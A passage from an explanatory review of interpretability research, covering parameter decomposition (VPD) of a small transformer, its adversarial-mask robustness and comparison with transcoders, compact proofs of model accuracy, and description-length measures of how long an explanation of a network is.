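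Bushnaq and colleagues also describe a more extreme failure. Someone could invent a separate component for every training input, choose its weights to give the right output there, and call the others unimportant. Each input would then need only one component, but the set would be a lookup table that explains nothing about how the network works. The table fails when the masks can switch other components back on, because those components interfere with the answer.

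Random masks reveal many such faults but can miss the worst ones. Suppose that 50 unimportant subcomponents each raise some quantity by 0.01 and 50 others each lower it by 0.01. Random values of r typically change the total by about 0.03, but keeping the 50 that raise it and removing the rest changes it by 0.5. VPD therefore also uses an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts r step by step to do as much damage as possible. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the adversary, they obtained decompositions that could do worse than random guessing under adversarial masks.

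However, they don't require a decomposition to survive every possible mask. Superposition produces small interference like that in the example, which normally cancels out, but an adversary that could tune its masks to one input could always make the interference add up. In evaluation, the adversary must use the same masks for every text in a batch, so it has to find faults that affect many inputs.

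If the subcomponents pass, explanations of separate inputs can be combined. Switching on the subcomponents that explain one input together with those that explain another should still give the right output for both. Understanding a network through its parts requires this property.

### Results on a small language model

The test model is a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embedding table. Bushnaq and colleagues started with 38,912 subcomponents across its 24 weight matrices. By the end of training, 9,972 were still live, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. The model used an average of 205 subcomponents at each position, or 2.1% of the live ones.

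The next table compares versions of the decomposed model, all without Δ. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| What stays switched on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents in full | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
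| Each subcomponent in proportion to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Ryan, the commenter who doubted that explanations could be much smaller than networks, had proposed 75% of the original compute as a test of success. The 82.4% is above that, but it only shows that the subcomponents almost add up to the original weights. When the model runs on just the parts that VPD marks as important, it is about as good as the original was after an eighth of its training. Its loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, which is about a third of a bit per token if the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual. By the same compute measure, an earlier sparse autoencoder recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4, though comparisons between different models are rough.

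The adversarial results are worse. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the masked model's predictions diverged from the original's as the adversary took more steps:

| Adversarial steps | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would diverge from the original by at most 10.8, if the measure averages over the original's predictions. So after 160 steps, the adversary had found a combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal did more damage than giving every token the same probability would. Bushnaq and colleagues think decompositions can be made much more robust, but they don't know how robust one must be before its separate explanations can safely be combined.

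### How long the description is

Calculations from the published counts don't show whether the decomposition takes fewer numbers than the weights. A subcomponent of an attention matrix, which is 768 × 768, takes 768 + 768 = 1,536 numbers. A subcomponent of one of the larger matrices in the MLP layers, which process each position separately, takes 768 + 3,072 = 3,840. The 9,972 live subcomponents therefore hold between 15 million and 38 million numbers, depending on the mix, while the matrices themselves hold about 28 million.

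The decomposition is much more compact in the second layer than in the first. In the second layer, 386 live subcomponents belong to attention matrices and 462 to MLP matrices. Together they hold about 2.4 million numbers, a third as many as the layer's 7.1 million weights. The first layer has 3,709 live subcomponents. At most 3,072 of them can belong to attention matrices, because VPD provided only that many, so the live subcomponents hold at least 7.2 million numbers, slightly more than the number of weights they describe.

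The clear gain is a shorter description for each input. The 205 subcomponents in use at an average position hold 0.3 to 0.8 million numbers, or 1% to 3% of the 28 million. A reader who already has the full set needs only about 1,440 bits to identify them.

But researchers first have to find out which subcomponents an input uses. The network that predicts this has about 539 million weights, calculated from its published dimensions, or eight times as many as the language model. The decomposed model can run without this network if every subcomponent is left on, but that doesn't show which few matter. Researchers can also search for the important subcomponents separately for each input, which takes many runs of the model.

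A complete explanation must also cover how the subcomponents interact, and 9,972 of them form almost 50 million pairs. The subcomponents run inside the original architecture, so a computer can run them without a list of these interactions, but a person needs some account of them to understand the network. A preliminary analysis by Bushnaq and colleagues suggests that interactions in the MLP layers tend to be simpler than the worst case, though they don't regard this as firm evidence.

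### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues trained two kinds of transcoder on the same language model. A per-layer transcoder approximates one MLP layer, while each feature of a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the outputs of several layers. When all four MLP layers were replaced and each method was trained in its usual way, VPD raised the loss less than either transcoder, both for a given number of active parts and for a given number of active parameters.

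VPD had an advantage in this test because it trains on the model's final predictions, while transcoders normally train to reproduce each layer's activations. When the transcoders were also trained on the final predictions, VPD lost its general lead. The best per-layer transcoders raised the loss by about 0.18 to 0.23 when tested under their training conditions, while VPD raised it by about 0.42 with all its important subcomponents.

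However, those transcoders depended heavily on receiving clean activations from the original model, which they had been trained on. When each one instead received the slightly wrong output of the transcoders before it, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 with either kind of input. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to suit one particular setup, rather than simply learning what each layer does.

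To compare how easy the parts are to interpret, researchers asked a language model to find the one text that did not activate a part, mixed in with several that did. VPD's subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoder features, provided that a subcomponent counted as active only where its importance was above 0.1.

VPD also avoided feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary breaks a general feature into many narrow ones. Four runs allowed between half and four times the standard number of subcomponents, and in each run between 6,500 and 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens. The transcoders used nearly all their features at every dictionary size. The total length of a VPD description therefore depends much less on the dictionary size the researcher chooses.

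Decompositions run with different random seeds agree only weakly. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each subcomponent with the most similar one from another run and scored their similarity on a scale where 1 means the two point the same way. The average was 0.28 for whole subcomponents, compared with 0.01 for untrained ones. Features of per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81, but that figure compares single directions, for which VPD scored about 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, a live subcomponent can be part of an accurate description of the network without belonging to a uniquely correct set of mechanisms.

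### Explaining a single word

Some behaviours can be described with very few subcomponents. In the second layer, most of the attention heads, which work in parallel, attend to recent tokens to some extent. One subcomponent of the query weights and one of the key weights, which together determine how much each position attends to others, account for this across the heads. Both subcomponents are important on more than 96% of tokens. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly.

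Predicting a particular word takes far more. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the subcomponents that matter for this prediction, using adversarial masks, and ended up with 150. They traced two main pathways through them:

- Subcomponents in the first layer respond to "princess", and attention in the last layer carries the information that she is female to the position of "lost". Removing the last subcomponent in this pathway from the full model changes its top prediction to "his".
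- Other subcomponents respond to the verb "lost" and make an object pronoun more likely.

Without adversarial or random masks, the same search kept only six subcomponents, which correspond almost exactly to these two pathways. Alone, the six predict "her" with a probability of 0.895, but this fell below 0.0005 when an adversary could switch other subcomponents back on. The six are enough to produce the word, but they leave out whatever stops the rest of the network from producing a different one. The set of 150 is also incomplete, since adversarial masks lowered its probability for "her" to 0.443.

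A similar search for "his" after "The prince lost" found 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the 150 from the princess sentence at the same positions. The six-part explanation of "his" also predicts "his" for the princess, which suggests that the model defaults to male pronouns.

Bushnaq and colleagues didn't try to explain all 150 subcomponents. Their diagrams reduce each interaction to a single number that applies to one sentence, and nobody could calculate the model's output from a diagram alone. They designed the method to use as few subcomponents as possible and keep each one simple, but they acknowledge that this is only a stand-in for a short description of the computation.

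### Editing the weights by hand

If a subcomponent's label is accurate, changing the subcomponent should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiley, but not on colons elsewhere. They changed the direction it writes so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, with an "o" for a mouth. The edit worked, with some side effects on other text.

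Bushnaq and colleagues compared their hand edit with LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the weights learned through ordinary training. Adapters trained on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects than the hand edit. Adapters trained on only ten examples had fewer side effects than the hand edit near the emoticons but more across the whole dataset. Bushnaq and colleagues admit that they picked an easy case, because the model had several subcomponents devoted almost entirely to emoticons. The result shows that at least one label was accurate enough to guide an edit, but it doesn't show that hand editing is better than training.

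A later hackathon project on the same model, *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, combined the two approaches by training only chosen subcomponents. Performance improved when the researcher narrowed these to the one whose label mentioned only German.

### Larger networks

In their announcement, *linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, the VPD team called parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. They are more cautious in their report, where they say that larger models will likely need better adversaries and better ways of predicting importance, and that they expect unforeseen problems. In the discussion below the announcement, a participant writing for the team conceded that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer that are all active on every token.

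Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) have since tested VPD on larger models, with poor results. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, they decomposed one weight matrix in each of three models, the largest of which was Qwen-3-8B, with about 8 billion parameters. On a matrix from Google's Gemma-2-2B, VPD's subcomponents scored 0.20 in an intruder test, the same as guessing, while Cao and colleagues' own method scored 0.62. They attribute the difference partly to the training signal, which for VPD comes from the model's final output, many layers later, and for their method comes from the output of the matrix itself. Adding the matrix's output to VPD's training signal improved VPD, but not to the level of their method. A team testing a competitor's method may not find its best settings, so the score of 0.20 suggests but does not prove that VPD fails at this scale.

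The two methods also have different aims. Cao and colleagues link each weight component to a feature of the activations and require the active components to reproduce what the matrix does. They dropped VPD's requirements that the components add up to the original weights and survive ablations, because those requirements had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. Their components may therefore be easier to interpret, but they may give less assurance that explanations of different inputs can be combined.

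Their description is also much longer in total. They decomposed a GPT-2 matrix of 768 × 3,072 weights into 24,576 components. By the same arithmetic, these would hold 94 million numbers if all were in use, 40 times as many as the matrix. The 32 components active on an average token hold about 123,000 numbers, or 5% of the matrix.

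## How to measure the length of an explanation

Counting VPD's subcomponents and the numbers in them measures only how long it takes to write down the parts. A reader with the full list still has to work out what the parts do together, which can take far longer than reading it. Similarly, a shorter parts list for a car would not explain how burning fuel turns the wheels.

### Short programs with long explanations

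A program of a few lines can add up the first n odd numbers, and the result is always n². For example, when n is 4, the sum is 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. One could check this by running the program for every n up to a million, but a one-line proof covers every n. Adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, to n² gives (n + 1)².

The second program takes a whole number, halves it if it is even, and multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd. It repeats this until it reaches 1. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps. Researchers have tried every starting number up to more than 10²⁰, and the program has always stopped, but nobody has proved that it always will.

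The two programs are about equally short, so their Kolmogorov complexity is about the same, but only the first has a known short explanation. Similarly, AlphaZero's rules and training code are short but give no direct way to predict how its network will play.

The crudest way to find out what a network does is to run it on every possible input and record every step. This record can be far longer than the list of weights, and it is a sensible baseline for the length of an explanation. A good explanation makes most of the record unnecessary, just as the proof about odd numbers makes a million test runs unnecessary.

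### Proof length as a measure

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a measure by asking how much computation it takes to prove that a network answers correctly at least a certain percentage of the time. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general scheme as a verifier V(θ, E), a program that takes the weights θ and an explanation E and returns an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach.

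A proof in this scheme consists of a program that calculates a percentage from the weights and a mathematical argument that this percentage cannot exceed the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The explanation determines which steps the program can simplify or skip. Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, because the written argument is short by comparison.

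The program assumes the worst about everything it doesn't check, so a wrong explanation produces a low guarantee, possibly close to 0%, but never a false one. An explanation therefore gets two scores, the length of the proof and the accuracy it guarantees. A guarantee of 0% needs no computation, while running the network on every input takes the longest but gives its exact accuracy.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

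Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ ≈ 16.8 million possible sequences, few enough to try them all. Each network has one attention head and no MLP, and its published dimensions imply 8,320 parameters. The team trained 151 networks from different random starts, each on less than 2.5% of the sequences. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

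The networks attend most to the largest number and copy it. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. In the sequence 12, 50, 49, 3, 50 therefore gets about 77% of the attention and 49 gets almost all the rest. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but the largest number is that small in only one sequence in 7,000.

The "cubic" proof uses a small part of this explanation. It checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. To cover the sequence 12, 50, 49, 3, it checks simpler versions such as 12, 50, 12, 3 and 49, 50, 49, 3. If the network is right on all the simpler versions, it must also be right on the original. This is roughly because attention takes a weighted average, so the effect of mixing 12 and 49 lies between their separate effects. The number of cases grows with the cube of the number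 of possible values instead of the fourth power.

"Sub-cubic" proofs avoid checking even these combinations of three. They rely on more of the explanation, such as the claim that the attention a number receives hardly depends on which number comes last.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
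| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

By these figures, the cubic proof is about 4 million times shorter than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is 4.6 percentage points lower. The brute-force figure looks too high, though. One run of a network with 8,320 parameters should take fewer than 100,000 operations, so running it on all the sequences should take fewer than 2⁴¹. Even by that lower estimate, the cubic proof would be more than 10,000 times shorter.

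The last two rows show how much a better explanation can raise the guarantee at the same length. Suppose one part of a network contributes 0 to the right answer in case A and 10 in case B, while another contributes 10 in case A and 0 in case B. The total is 10 in both cases, but a proof that takes the worst case for each part separately can guarantee only 0. Someone who knows that the second contribution depends mainly on the case can add most of it to the first before looking for the worst case. This refinement doubled the guarantee. Similarly, sub-cubic proofs that reduced the table of attention scores to a single simple pattern gave higher guarantees for networks whose tables were closer to that pattern.

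The cubic proof's advantage over brute force grows with the size of the problem. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 88.4%.

### Unexplained dimensions

The number of operations doesn't show how much understanding went into a proof. Gross and colleagues measure that understanding by unexplained dimensionality. This is the number of values someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour completely, assuming the proof is right about the network's structure.

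A brute-force proof assumes no structure, so it has to look up the score the network gives each of 64 possible answers on each of 64⁴ sequences. That is 64⁵ = 2³⁰ values, about 1.1 billion. The cubic proof uses the fact that five tables determine all the scores. Three of the tables have 64 × 64 entries and two have 4 × 64, for a total of 12,800. Once rounded to a power of two, this is consistent with the published figure of 2¹⁴.

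Across the 102 proof strategies that the team tried, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, which is some evidence that understanding makes the proofs shorter. But the 12,800 entries in the tables outnumber the network's 8,320 parameters, because each table is a product of smaller weight matrices. A proof can therefore use real understanding and still leave more dimensions unexplained than the network has parameters, so unexplained dimensionality is useful for comparing proofs but doesn't measure the information in the weights.

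### Small errors that add up

Shorter proofs usually give weaker guarantees, partly because any simplification loses detail. Gross and colleagues identify the small errors that an explanation leaves over as a more serious obstacle. For example, the main pattern in the table of attention scores is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so it alone describes the table very well. But the table is a product of several matrices, and a shorter proof would simplify each matrix without multiplying them together. If the proof has to assume that the leftover errors combine in the worst way, its error bound becomes orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the guarantee worthless.

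Multiplying out the matrices would show that the errors stay small, but the shorter proof is meant to avoid that work. Gross and colleagues suspect that such errors often fail to build up for no short, readable reason. If so, proof length can greatly overstate the complexity of what a network does. A simple mechanism surrounded by random leftovers would need a long proof, most of it spent ruling out the unlikely case that the errors build up. Bushnaq and colleagues have a similar problem with their adversarial masks. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about typical errors instead of the worst possible ones.

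### From toy tasks to language models

Later work applied compact proofs to networks that had learned group operations, such as combining two rotations into a third. A more detailed explanation again gave a better guarantee for a proof of the same length, according to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026). But researchers had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task, and writing one about a language model is hardly possible.

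*Interactions between crosscoder features* proposes generating the proofs from crosscoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but describe the activations of many layers with one shared set of features. The proof follows the error from layer to layer:

error after layer l ≤ K × (error after layer l − 1) + new error in layer l

K is the largest factor by which layer l can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and every layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound after ten layers is 10.23, about a thousand times the error that any one layer adds.

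Part of the new error comes from interactions between features. To keep the proof simple, the method treats each MLP neuron as if it responded only to its strongest feature on each input. In ordinary crosscoders for TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature provided only about 30% of a neuron's total input from all features. Penalizing the other features during training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the activations.

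In one layer, keeping only each neuron's strongest feature preserved 10% of the model performance that an ordinary crosscoder recovered, compared with 63% for a crosscoder trained with a moderate penalty. This suggests that training can make features easier to understand separately, as Ayonrinde and colleagues' independent additivity requires. The approach gives a useful guarantee within a single MLP layer, but not for the whole model.

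Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, used automated verifiers to obtain a different kind of guarantee. For single layers of GPT-2 and other language models, they calculated the most that a sparse autoencoder or transcoder could deviate from the original in any one activation, over a continuous range of activations based on paraphrases of a sentence. For a sparse autoencoder early in GPT-2, the maximum was typically below 1, about as much as paraphrasing can change the model's own activations. The deviations were larger in later layers, and the researchers confirmed by searching directly for bad inputs that the errors were not just a product of cautious bounds.

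Training a sparse autoencoder with verification in mind lowered the certified maximum in one layer by about 90% and the number of active features by 81%. An explanation can therefore become both shorter and more reliable. However, the verifiers can't yet handle a full model, so Ladner and Althoff built the range for each layer from examples instead of tracing every paraphrase through the network. Their guarantee covers how closely the replacement for one layer matches that layer near a given sentence, whereas a compact proof covers all of the model's inputs.

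### What a dictionary costs

Ayonrinde and colleagues measure the length of a sparse autoencoder's explanation as the number of bits needed to send a layer's activations to someone else:

length = bits for the active features + bits for the dictionary

The dictionary's size is fixed, so it matters less as the data grow. In the GPT-2 example, describing the features saves 3,971 bits per token compared with sending the activations directly. The dictionary's 19.2 million numbers take about 134 million bits at 7 bits each, so the total savings exceed the dictionary's size after about 34,000 tokens.

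Sending the text can take fewer bits than sending the activations. The text takes at most 16 bits per token, and a receiver who has GPT-2 can use it to calculate the activations exactly. If the model has to be sent too, its 124 million parameters add about 4 billion bits at 32 bits each, so sending the model and the text becomes shorter than sending features after about 3 million tokens. The features are still useful because people can interpret them one at a time.

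Counting bits can also show when a narrow feature is worth having. Suppose properties A and B each occur in 10% of inputs. A dictionary can have two features, one for each property, or three, for "A only", "B only" and "both". The table counts only the bits needed to specify which features are active.

| How often A and B occur together | Dictionary | Active features per input | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
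| 1% of inputs | two features | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 1% of inputs | three features | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 9% of inputs | two features | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 9% of inputs | three features | 0.11 | 0.60 |

Minimising the number of active features always produces a third feature for the combination of A and B, but minimising description length does so only when A and B often occur together. That is also when a person might want a separate name for the combination.

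Description length can also favour nested features. Suppose half of all inputs mention an animal and half of those animals are birds. Separate features for "bird" and "other animal" take 1.62 bits per input. Nested features take 1.5 bits, because they specify whether there is an animal and, only if there is, whether it is a bird. Sparsity alone would favour the separate features, because at most one of them is active at a time.

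### Trading complexity for faithfulness

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, a theoretical paper accepted at an ICML 2026 workshop, extends description length from activations to explanations of a whole model. It recommends choosing the least complex explanation that meets a fixed standard of faithfulness. The usual two-part code adds the length of the model to the length needed to encode its errors. In this method, the user can instead set the acceptable error in advance, because the network being explained is known exactly and contains no measurement noise.

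The explanation must make it possible to reconstruct each component to within that error. Calling a component "a mathematical function" would be true and very short, but nobody could rebuild the component from it. The paper argues that if the explanation of every component passes this test, together they recover the behaviour of the whole network. This is true if the reconstructions are exact, but small errors can build up from layer to layer, as they do in compact proofs.

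The complexity of an explanation has two parts:

- the representation cost, which is the number of bits needed to describe the components and how they connect
- the interpretation cost, which is the number of bits needed to relate the components to concepts people understand

Splitting a component shortens the explanation only if it saves more bits in representing the component than it adds in interpreting it. Suppose a component takes 10,000 bits to represent, and it can be split into five parts of 1,000 bits each, with 500 bits for their connections. The split saves 4,500 bits of representation. It is worthwhile if the new parts take 2,000 more bits to interpret, but it makes the explanation longer if they take 6,000 more.

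Nobody knows how to measure the second cost, which depends on the reader. The paper suggests a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures people are likely to find easy, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. If the code ranks models in the same order as their true interpretation costs, any compression that leaves behaviour unchanged is guaranteed to improve the explanation. But choosing such a code requires knowing what people find easy, so the measurement problem remains. The paper also notes that its measure of complexity assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, and suggests epiplexity as a possible remedy.

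### Describing the weights or the computation

Bushnaq and colleagues ask which description researchers should try to shorten. Sparse autoencoders shorten the description of a network's activations, and VPD shortens the description of its weights, but the ultimate goal is a short description of the computation, the steps that turn the input into the output.

A description of the weights can be much longer or much shorter than a description of the computation. A 768 × 768 matrix that copies its input unchanged needs 768 rank-one subcomponents, which contain more than a million numbers in total, but "leave everything as it is" describes its effect completely. Conversely, a single rank-one subcomponent can take part in a complicated computation. It passes on only one number, scaled differently for each neuron it feeds. If it feeds 3,072 ReLU neurons that switch on at different values of that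 number, a graph of the layer's output against that number can have 3,072 bends.

VPD's frequency penalty corrects for one way in which simple-looking weights can produce complicated behaviour, but Bushnaq and colleagues suspect there are others. They say that finding a general measure of how simple a component's computation is remains an open problem. Compact proofs come closer because they measure the work needed to be sure of what a network does, but the amount of work depends on the claim. Proving that a network is right 95% of the time may take far more or far less work than proving that it never makes one particular mistake.
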